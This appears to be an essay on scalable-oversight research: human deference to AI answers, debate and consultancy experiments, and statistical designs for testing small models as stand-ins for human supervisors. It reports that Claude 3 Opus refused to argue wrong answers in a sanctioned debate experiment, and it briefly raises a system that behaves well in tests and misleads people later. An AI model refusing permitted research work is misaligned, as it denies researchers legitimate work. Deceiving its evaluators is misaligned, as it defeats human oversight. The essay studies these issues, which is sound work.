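Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that most people could not answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two options, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always accepted it would score 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read an argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and those who only had the conversation scored 69%, but neither group scored higher than the model.

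A longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that the arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with model judges when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. When the stronger model had chosen correctly, debate made their model judges do worse, but people did not do worse. Using a model as a stand-in for people would therefore have correctly predicted the benefit of debate, but also a harm that people did not experience.

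In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up to check its answer. The researchers ran the experiment in two waves.

| | People | With guidance (%) | Without guidance (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
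| First wave | 67 | 72 | 74 | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 39 | 75 | 74 | 0.54 |
| Both waves | 106 | 73 | 74 | 0.19 |

Overall, the guidance made no significant difference. The researchers could have concluded that it did harm if they had stopped after the first wave. The second wave had different instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer, either of which might have changed the result. But the difference between the waves is less than twice its standard error, so it may also be due to chance.

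Researching a question often made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

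The guidance was also poor. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about better guidance or full debates.

Recchia and colleagues report that ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues did not assign these ten at random, but the wider spread suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers pulled most people towards its own score of 75%.

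Newer models have not removed the problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The second gain was not significant, but the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports that novices followed the AI's suggestions more than experts did. This raised the novices' overall accuracy but led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

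A model standing in for human supervisors would therefore have to defer about as much as people do. But how much people defer may depend on the study. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was right most of the time, while judges in most debate experiments faced a consultant that was wrong half the time. A model that matches people in one setting may not match them in the other.

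### Non-programmers judging code

In most studies of debate with human judges, researchers have hidden a text from the judge. A team at New York University tried to test a gap in skill instead, by asking people who could not program to judge arguments about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, after which the team dropped the project in that form.

Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs. The five judges had worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. They had to pick the correct output after a debate or a consultancy, and could search the web.

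| | Programs | Debater and consultant | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | Easy | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Consultancy did better in both pilots, the reverse of Khan and colleagues' result with people. But a difference as large as 16 versus 19 correct answers out of 20 would arise by chance about a third of the time even if all the judgements were independent, and they were not, because the judges in each pilot answered the same four questions.

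The team stopped mainly because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. For a program that counted sentences beginning with the word "I", the consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contained one, and it resorted to claims about an "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy programs it sometimes switched sides. On harder programs it more readily defended wrong answers, but it also made more mistakes when defending right ones.

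The postmortem's author therefore does not count the pilots as evidence against debate. If a dishonest consultant can't fool a non-programmer, the experiment doesn't reproduce the danger that debate is supposed to reduce. Current models are much better at programming and could probably argue more competently about hard programs, but they may still refuse to mislead a judge.

While developing the prompts, the team also considered using a model as the judge. They did not try this because a model that is good at judging arguments probably already knows the right answer. The model would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming. Such a model is hard to build, and hard to check without a human study.

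### How noise limits a correlation

If researchers test the same methods twice, with different people each time, the correlation between the two sets of results estimates the reliability of the human arm. A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation in the methods' scores reflects real differences between the methods and half is chance. The model arm is usually more reliable, because running a model thousands of times is inexpensive.

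Chance variation in either arm weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human arm × reliability of the model arm)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, the human arm has a reliability of 0.5 and the model arm has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.60. A researcher might conclude that the model supervisors are mediocre stand-ins for humans, when most of the shortfall comes from noise in the human study. Even with a true correlation of 1, the observed correlation would be only 0.67. A second human study would correlate with the first at only 0.5, so the model arm would predict the first study's result better than the second human study would.

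If the extra participants and questions are like the first ones, doubling the size of the human study raises its reliability from 0.5 to 0.67. Quadrupling it raises reliability to 0.8 and the expected correlation with the model arm to 0.76.

Deference can make the problem worse. If people mostly accept the model's answer whichever method is used, the methods' true scores will be close together, and more of the variation in their measured scores will be due to chance.

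The formula gives the correlation to expect on average, and a study with few methods can land far above or below it. Across Carro and colleagues' six protocols, for example, the human results have a variance of about 34 around their mean. A typical standard error of 5 points accounts for about 25 of this, which leaves a reliability of roughly 0.26, though it could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5 given the range of standard errors. At 0.26, even a perfect stand-in with no noise of its own would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 on average. The rank correlation with Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.83, so some of that agreement is probably luck.

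Noise in the two arms can also be correlated, though the formula assumes it is independent. If both arms use the same small set of questions, and those questions happen to suit one method, that method will look good in both arms and the observed correlation between them will be too high.

### Repeating the human arm

When the human and model arms disagree, the human results may be the ones that are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the human arm with new people and the same methods, instructions and kinds of question. If the two human runs rank the methods alike and the model ranks them differently, the model's ranking is probably wrong. If the human runs differ from each other as much as they differ from the model, they are too inconsistent to show whether the model predicts human results well.

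The nearest examples in oversight research suggest that the differences can be large. Three groups in Carro and colleagues' study followed the same procedure until they read a debate, but their gains from reading it ranged from 3.8 to 16.3 points. That spread is larger than most of the differences between the protocols the study compared.

Research on machine translation shows how to measure the stability of human results. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had several professional translators rate the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. The average Kendall's τ between two translators' rankings of the systems was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, and 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. Even professionals' rankings were therefore unstable until they had rated many documents.

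Riley and colleagues also simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. They counted how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. This is stricter than a correlation, because a single reversal counts as a failure.

A cheaper check is to split one study's participants randomly into two halves and compare the rankings. Each half is smaller than the full study, so the comparison understates the full study's reliability unless researchers correct for size. It also misses the effects of anything the halves share, such as the instructions, the pay and the debaters. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 as the debater, whereas Khan and colleagues found debate better with GPT-4-Turbo. Splitting either study in half would not have revealed this disagreement.

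## How to run a matched experiment and read its result

Most comparisons of human and model supervisors have had too few people or methods, and researchers could often adjust the model arm after seeing the human results. A team with a moderate budget could avoid all these problems.

### The design

The following steps suit methods that help a judge reach a verdict, such as debate.

1. Collect two-option questions with known answers. Non-experts should get about 60% right without help, and the strong model should do much better. Divide the questions at random into a main set and a reserve set.
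2. Choose a baseline, such as no help, and at least six methods.
3. Run the model arm on the main set.
4. Register the model arm's results publicly as predictions about people, before anyone has collected human data.
5. Run the human arm on the main set, with people assigned to methods at random.
6. Repeat both arms on the reserve set with new people, changing nothing else.

Questions about short programs would work well, because a computer can check the answers and people who can't program lack skill, not just information. The six methods might be a consultancy, a one-round debate, a three-round debate, a critic's comments, a list of things to check, and a worked solution with no argument for it. A pilot should confirm that the strong model can defend wrong answers convincingly. The New York University team dropped its code debates mainly because its models couldn't do this.

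Researchers should include some methods that look unpromising. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 156 psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A small-model supervisor with this tendency would look accurate if researchers tested it only on methods that help.

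The registered predictions should specify the model, the prompts and every other setting, because these choices can change the result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) re-examined a published study that had used a language model to simulate survey respondents. Across 66 reasonable configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who chose the configuration after seeing the human data could therefore have reported either weak or strong agreement.

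The reserve set is necessary because researchers will probably try several stand-ins and keep the one that best matches people on the main set. Part of that match will be luck, and researchers need new questions to measure how much. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but similarly held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks.

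Training methods, such as the confidence loss, need a slightly different human arm. One set of human labels can serve every method that differs only in how the student learns from the labels, so adding another method takes more computing time but no more human work. But the researchers should collect labels from several separate groups of people and train students on each group's labels. Otherwise, a result may depend on one group's mistakes.

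### Three ways to match the supervisors

Researchers also need a rule for choosing the model that stands in for people. They could match the model to people on accuracy, on available information and time, or on pattern of errors, and what they match determines what the experiment tests.

| What the model shares with people | How to arrange it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Test a range of models and pick the one whose unaided score is closest to people's | Does a method's gain depend on anything besides how often the supervisor is right? |
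| Information and time | Hide the same texts, allow the same tools, and limit how much the model can read or reason | Do people and models with the same handicap benefit from the same methods? |
| Pattern of errors | Train a model on people's answers to other questions, or alter correct labels to reproduce people's mistakes | Do people still respond differently to a method when they and the model start with the same mistakes? |

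Accuracy is the easiest property to match. A pilot with 400 human judgements measures an accuracy near 60% with a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is precise enough to choose among models of clearly different ability. Equal starting accuracy also gives both kinds of supervisor the same room to improve, but it doesn't make their mistakes alike.

Time limits have no exact equivalent for a model, but limiting how much text it sees can approximate one. If a person has three minutes to check a 5,000-word story and reads 240 words a minute, the model standing in for them could see about 720 words of it, perhaps the passages that a search for words in the question would find. The model would have too much information if it read the whole story and too little if it saw none of it.

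To match errors, researchers need a sample of human answers, which should come from questions outside both test sets. In experiments on training methods, they can then alter correct labels, as Burns and colleagues did. For example, if people miss half of the questions about loops and a fifth of the rest, researchers can flip labels at those rates. An experiment on judging would need a model trained on the human answers, because a judge has to read the debate.

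Model judgements are cheap enough for a team to run three model arms, one for each rule, beside a single human arm. If the model with matched accuracy ranks the methods wrongly and the model with matched errors ranks them correctly, the kind of mistake probably matters, and future stand-ins should make the same kinds of mistakes as people. If all three models rank the methods wrongly in the same way, people may be using the methods differently from the models, for instance by deferring to the AI system more often. The team should register which model is its main stand-in, because testing three models makes it more likely that one will match the human result by luck.

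### How many judgements it takes

The test statistic is the method's gain with people minus its gain with models:

D = (people with the method − people with the baseline) − (models with the method − models with the baseline)

If debate raises people's accuracy from 60% to 72% and a model's from 60% to 65%, D is 12 − 5, or 7 points. D combines four measured accuracies, each with its own chance error, so it is noisier than any of them. When accuracy is near some value p and the judgements are independent, the number needed in each of the four cells is:

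n = 4 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the researchers want to detect, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size). For p = 0.6 and d = 0.10, n is about 750. If the researchers can collect enough model judgements to make chance error in the model arm negligible, the 4 becomes a 2 and each human cell needs about 380.

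| Difference to detect (points) | Judgements in each of four cells | Judgements in each human cell, with unlimited model judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 95 |
| 10 | 750 | 380 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

A baseline and six methods would therefore need 7 × 380, or 2,660, human judgements. Carro and colleagues, by comparison, had 507 people in five conditions, or about 100 in each.

The human arm needs more judgements if each person makes several, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The required total is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between them. For ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the human arm needs about 3,900 judgements from roughly 390 people.

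Testing six methods also gives six chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by six, which raises the number of independent judgements needed per human cell from 380 to about 580.

The number of methods limits how significant a match between two rankings can be, however many people take part. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in 24. A two-sided test also counts a perfect reversal, so even a perfect match has p = 2 ÷ 24, or 0.083, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. With five methods, a perfect match has p = 2 ÷ 120, or 0.017, but swapping one pair of neighbours raises p to 0.083. With six, the result is still significant after two separate pairs of neighbours swap places (p = 0.033), so six is a sensible minimum.

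### When two gains count as equal

If D is not significantly different from zero, the gains may be equal, or the study may be too small to reveal a difference. To show that the gains are close enough, researchers must choose an equivalence margin before seeing the data. This margin is the largest difference they are willing to ignore.

The margin should depend on the decision. Suppose the model arm predicts that debate will add 15 points, and debate is worth using if it adds at least 5. The prediction can then be up to 10 points too high without changing the right choice, so 10 is a reasonable margin. At the 5% level, the gains count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for D lies between −10 and +10. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin.

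The table applies this margin to five possible human results. The model gain is 15 points in every row, with negligible chance error.

| Judgements per human cell | Gain with people | D | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 13 | −2 | −9 to 5 | −8 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 380 | 9 | −6 | −13 to 1 | −12 to 0 | Undecided |
| 380 | 4 | −11 | −18 to −4 | −17 to −5 | Different |
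| 100 | 13 | −2 | −16 to 12 | −13 to 9 | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 12 | −3 | −5 to −1 | −5 to −1 | Different, but by too little to matter |

With 100 judgements per cell, a 2-point difference between gains shows neither that they are equal nor that they differ, though many papers would report it as "no significant difference". If the true gains are equal, an experiment needs about 410 judgements per human cell for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and about 1,650 for a margin of 5 points. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) allows model estimates to replace human responses only if they pass an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. It excludes safety-critical claims, which still need independent human validation.

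A test of a small-model supervisor's predictions should check both ends of the margin, because a model that underestimates people's gains can lead researchers to discard good methods. A researcher who only wants to know whether people benefit at least nearly as much as the model did can use a non-inferiority test, which checks one end.

The gains in these calculations are in percentage points of accuracy, not PGR. PGR divides by the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, so when that gap is small, small measurement errors can change PGR a lot. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, the student 82% and the ceiling 84%, for a PGR of 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the supervisor's measured score were 2 points higher, and 1 if the ceiling's were 2 points lower. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, an error of 2 points in the student's score changes PGR by only 0.07. Researchers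 should therefore set a minimum gap in advance and report only accuracy when the gap is smaller.

### What different outcomes would mean

The best result for the stand-in would be a registered ranking that holds in the human arm and again on the reserve set. The method that ranked first in the model arm should also score within a few points of the best method in the human arm. The evidence would be stronger if the model arm had correctly predicted that a plausible method would fail, because a stand-in with which every method appears to help could not have predicted a failure.

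The clearest evidence against the stand-in would be a method that reliably improved results with the model and reliably worsened them with people. The stand-in would also have failed if the method that won in the model arm did much worse with people than the best method for them, and a second human run confirmed the gap. If the rankings matched on the main set but not on the reserve set, the researchers probably fitted the stand-in to the main set.

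Some outcomes would be uninformative:

- The interval for D is so wide that it includes both zero and differences large enough to matter.
- People do about equally well with every method, so there is no real order for the model to predict.
- Judges are nearly always right, even when the consultant argues for the wrong answer.
- The rankings match only because one method is obviously bad, and the order of the others is no better than chance.
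- Two human runs differ from each other as much as either differs from the model.

The predictions should treat methods with nearly equal gains as tied. Hullman and colleagues warn that rankings from simulated participants are coarser than they look, and that measuring how much coarser requires comparing them with human data.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Human judgements are the expensive part of a matched experiment, but model judgements can make each one more informative. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many model labels with a few human ones. The model labels a large set of questions, and both the model and people label a small random sample of the same kind. The sample shows how far the model's labels are from people's on average:

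estimate for people = model's average on the large set − (model's average on the sample − people's average on the sample)

Suppose a model judges 10,000 debates and gets 70% right. On a further 400 debates, the model gets 72% right and people get 63%. The model scores 9 points higher than people on those 400, so the estimate of people's accuracy is 70 − 9, or 61%. This method gives the right answer on average even if the model is badly biased, because the human judgments measure the bias.

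The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is:

1.96 × √(variance of the difference between model and human results ÷ 400 + variance of the model's results ÷ 10,000)

The first term dominates, so the benefit depends on how often the model and people are right on the same questions. If they differ often, the correction adds more noise than the extra labels remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the model's labels count. The estimate uses only human labels at λ = 0 and is the original formula at λ = 1. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a good choice of λ it is guaranteed to be no noisier than human labels alone.

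The table shows the margin of error in the example for two levels of disagreement.

| Questions on which only one of them is right (%) | People alone | λ = 1 | Best λ | Equivalent number of human labels with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | ±4.7 | ±3.5 | ±3.3 (λ = 0.75) | 800 |
| 25 | ±4.7 | ±4.9 | ±4.3 (λ = 0.46) | 490 |

Savings in practice have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 model predictions were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions alone. In two large social surveys, the improvement was up to 14%.

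Researchers also need human labels for every method, because the model's bias may differ between methods. Suppose a model overestimates people's accuracy by 2 points when they have no help and by 9 points when they use debate. If researchers measured only the first bias, they would subtract 2 points from both scores and still overestimate the gain from debate by 7 points. Prediction-powered inference therefore makes human tests of a new method cheaper but cannot replace them.

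### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler check that researchers could run during a pilot. It takes at least three people and usually 50 to 100 questions. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the others:

1. For each question, see whether the model or the absent person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
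2. Calculate the share of questions on which the model does at least as well, and the share on which the person does.
3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

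Suppose that, over 100 questions, the model matches the others better than one crowdworker on 15, worse on 12 and equally well on 73. The model does at least as well as the crowdworker on a share of 0.88 of the questions, and the crowdworker does at least as well as the model on 0.85. The 3-point lead alone could easily be due to chance, but with the allowance of 0.1 the model wins clearly (p of about 0.007). In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nine of ten datasets had at least one model that passed with some form of prompting.

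This test requires the same people to label all the questions, which is rarely practical in debate experiments because each judgement takes a long time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each question, it randomly replaces one of several people's labels with the model's, then checks whether agreement within the panel falls too far. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so with panels of the standard size, agreement can fall from 0.60 to 0.56. About 100 questions are often enough. Models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing.

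Passing either test shows that a model's labels are similar to people's, but not that the model predicts which methods help people. A researcher would have to repeat the test under each method, since a model may resemble people when it works alone but not after a debate.

The tests can also favour models that are poor stand-ins for people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible model on their measure always gives the majority answer. Such a model would be more consistent than any individual person, and AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator had the same problem.

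### From today's non-experts to superhuman systems

Even a perfect match in a matched experiment would only concern today's people and today's models. The argument that it says something about overseeing superhuman systems has four premises:

1. Methods rank alike with small models and with today's non-experts.
2. Non-experts supervising today's models are in much the same position as everyone will be in when supervising superhuman ones.
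3. A superhuman system will not find people's mistakes much easier to copy or exploit than today's models do.
4. The best methods will stay the best as the gap between supervisor and system grows.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

A matched experiment tests whether methods rank the same under small-model and human supervisors, but only for the methods and tasks it includes. For example, agreement on debate doesn't imply agreement on training losses. The best way to address this is to run a separate matched experiment for each class of method. Later experiments should cost less because researchers can reuse the software and much of the design, but there will always be some new method that none of them covered.

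Today's non-experts may be a poor stand-in for tomorrow's supervisors, because the knowledge they lack has already been written down by other people for the model to learn from. Burns and colleagues expect that a superhuman system may learn its most advanced abilities in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, and that these abilities may be harder to draw out. Researchers can address this by choosing tasks that the model learned without human answers but that a computer can still check, such as a game it learned by playing against itself. If the methods rank the same way on these tasks, the comparison becomes more plausible, although few important tasks have such clear scores.

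As students improve, they may also get better at copying people's mistakes but not small models' mistakes, so the human and model arms could give similar results today but different results later. Researchers can watch for this by training students of several sizes on the same human labels and measuring how often each student repeats its supervisor's wrong answers. If larger students copied more of people's mistakes, the premise that small-model supervisors predict results with human supervisors would be in doubt. This check would not reveal a system that deliberately behaved well in tests and misled people later.

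The ranking of methods can change with the size of the gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students, but far better when the student was much larger than its supervisor. An experiment with only a small gap would have ranked the two methods incorrectly for large gaps. Researchers can therefore test every method at several gap sizes. If one method's lead over the baseline grows from 4 to 7 to 9 points as the gap widens and another's shrinks from 9 to 6 to 2, the first is more likely to be the better choice at a larger gap. This is still uncertain, because no experiment today can include the gap that matters.

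Another objection is that researchers who can run the human tests needed to validate the stand-in could just use people. Hullman and colleagues raise a version of this for simulated survey participants, asking whether researchers with enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy with that data alone. For a single comparison of a few methods, the human data is often enough, and researchers should skip the stand-in.

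A small-model supervisor becomes useful when there are many methods to compare. Testing 50 methods and a baseline on people, at 380 judgements each, takes 19,380 judgements. If a small model screens the methods first, researchers can test only its top five on people, along with three randomly chosen rejected methods and the baseline, which takes 3,420 judgements. Testing the rejected methods gives some idea of what the screening missed. Reinforcement learning needs even more judgements, because the supervisor has to score new answers constantly, faster than people could.

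These savings are worthwhile only if the model's ranking helps predict how the methods would rank with human supervisors. If it doesn't, the five finalists are a random selection, and the best of the 50 methods has only a one in ten chance of being among them.
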